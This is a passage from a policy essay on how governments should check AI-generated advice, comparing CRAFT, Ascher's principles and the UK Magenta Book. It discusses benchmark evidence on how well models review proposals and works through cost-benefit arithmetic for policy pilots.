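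One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Even a forecaster whose ranges are exactly right in the long run will capture six or fewer results out of ten about 12 per cent of the time. A department would therefore have to keep the scores in one place for years. Britain has a registry that could serve as a model. The UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) encourages departments to register their evaluation plans in advance, in proportion to each evaluation's importance.

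### What current guidance covers

The CRAFT principles, which Fourie and colleagues published in July 2026, are named after control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Officials should:

- decide what a model is for, and stay able to do the work without it;
- verify its output against original sources and have experts test it;
- name a person who answers for each decision it contributed to;
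- find out whom it has under-represented, and consult other sources about them;
- disclose its use, more fully when it shaped the substance than when it tidied the grammar.

Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by disclosing that an LLM helped to collect their material and drafted their summary table.

Ascher, a lawyer at the organisation Governing for Impact, proposes principles for American agencies that use LLMs to write regulations. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to draft proposed rules with Google's Gemini. Ascher says agencies should treat a model like a capable junior employee whose work needs a manager's review. Reviewers should see the prompts, because a leading prompt can produce the answer its author wanted. The more harm a mistake could do, the more senior the reviewer should be. Agencies should generate no more text than their staff have time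 to evaluate, or review will become a formality.

The table compares these proposals with the *Magenta Book*.

| Condition | CRAFT | Ascher | *Magenta Book* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sources | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its advice on AI |
| Effect occurred somewhere | Only through expert review | Only through staff review | Yes, through reviews of evidence and impact evaluation |
| Mechanism can operate here | Only through expert review | Only through staff review | Yes, by testing the assumption behind each step |
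| Support factors present | In part, by seeking missing perspectives | No specific check | Yes, by studying local conditions |
| Implementer will carry it out | No | No | Yes, through pilots and checks on delivery |
| Effect survives scale | No | No | Yes, through evaluation during expansion |

The CRAFT principles are about using a model responsibly, so an official could follow all of them and still sign a tutoring contract in a city with no tutors. This isn't really a fault in the principles, but there is a danger that a department will treat its responsible use of AI as a reason to think the policy will work.

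The *Magenta Book* covers all six conditions, but officials have to apply it early enough. Its companion, the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), explains how to compare the costs, benefits and risks of options. Officials can apply both manuals to AI advice without a new theory of evidence, though the *Magenta Book* warns that AI techniques built on statistical associations cannot establish cause and effect by themselves.

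### Whether a second AI can do the review

A department short of staff may be tempted to have one model review another's advice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points above the other.

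Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Nearly all the other models were too close to 50 per cent to rule out luck. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about 10 points.

Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when allowed to reason for longer, so later models may do better. But Baig and colleagues found two biases that would matter in a policy review. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, the models also gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. A model could therefore give a recommendation a good review only because it neatly answers the minister's question.

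The human standard is less reliable than the 77 per cent suggests, because researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions and the selection of clear cases. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with experts and can't show whether the experts were right. Si and colleagues had already found that experts rated an AI's research ideas too highly before anyone tried them.

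An AI reviewer's judgments can depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older model that anyone can download, caught only 5.4 per cent of the research proposals that experts considered weak and passed all the strong ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6 per cent of the weak proposals but passed only 74.4 per cent of the strong ones.

If those rates applied to the invented policy and the review were free, the lenient review would raise the expected gain from 8 to about 10, and the harsh one to about 18. So a reviewer that rejects a quarter of good policies can still be more useful than a lenient one. But the rates probably wouldn't apply to this policy, because a reviewer that reads only the proposal can't check whether the city has tutors.

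A second model is better suited to narrower jobs, such as comparing claims with their sources, listing unstated assumptions and arguing the other side. Ascher also recommends asking a model the same question more than once, because different answers reveal uncertainty. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since they will all omit any fact missing from the model's training data and prompt, such as the last bus leaving at half past three.

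### When to ask for less

All this takes time, and people who need a good policy suffer while they wait. To include that harm in the pilot calculation, suppose that waiting reduces the value of a working policy by D. The perfect pilot is still worth running if 0.6 × D is less than the 35 it adds, so D can be as high as 58, about a third of the policy's benefits. The outside body's pilot adds only 10.2, and the chance that the policy both works and passes is 0.54, so D can be no higher than about 19, and a long wait for a pilot like that can easily be worse than acting at once.

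A pilot is also worth less when the ministry is already confident. If the chance of success is 95 per cent, acting at once is worth 0.95 × 180 − 100 = 71, and the perfect pilot is worth the same, 0.95 × 80 − 5 = 71. Researchers had already run ten randomised trials of conditional cash transfers in nine countries, for example, and Bates and Glennerster think that running another for every new programme would be a poor use of scarce money. Checking that clinics and schools exist would still be worthwhile.

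In an emergency there may be no time for a pilot, but within a day a government can still check the cited sources, call the people who will carry out the policy, and write down a forecast. If it doesn't have enough vaccines or cash grants for everyone at first, it can choose the first recipients by lottery, which is fair and creates a comparison group. It can also give the measure an expiry date, so that continuing it requires a new decision.

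Officials should apply the same checks to AI and human advice, even though human advisers rarely meet this standard. But a model can produce twenty plans in the time a consultant takes to write one, while checking each plan by calling firms and visiting schools takes as long as before. An official who can check only two plans properly should therefore ask for only two or three.

Better forecasts could replace some trials. In the invented example, a free forecast that passes 90 per cent of the good policies is worth more than the outside body's pilot if it passes fewer than 62.5 per cent of the bad ones. To beat the ministry's own imperfect pilot, it would have to pass fewer than 22.5 per cent of the bad ones. Current models may already meet the easier standard for some policies. We can't tell from Vivalt's results, since she did not compare implementers.

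The amount of evidence a government requires should depend on what is at stake and whether it can undo the decision. If the ministry could recover half its 100 by stopping a failed policy, acting at once would be worth 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 50 = 28. The outside body's pilot would be worth 28.2, so there would be little reason to run it, but the perfect pilot would still be worth 43. The *Magenta Book* likewise accepts light monitoring for low-risk policies backed by good evidence. It reserves large evaluations for policies that are costly, uncertain, prominent or especially informative, and it judges cost by the full eventual rollout, not just the pilot.

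A tax office that wants to try a model's reminder letter can check its facts and send it to a random half of late payers next week. A school system should pilot tutoring contracts in its own schools and keep the right to end them after a year. A law that creates permanent jobs or a new court needs much more evidence before it passes, even if it costs little in the first year. Officials should also be sceptical of promises that a policy is temporary, as Kenya's fixed-term teaching contracts show.
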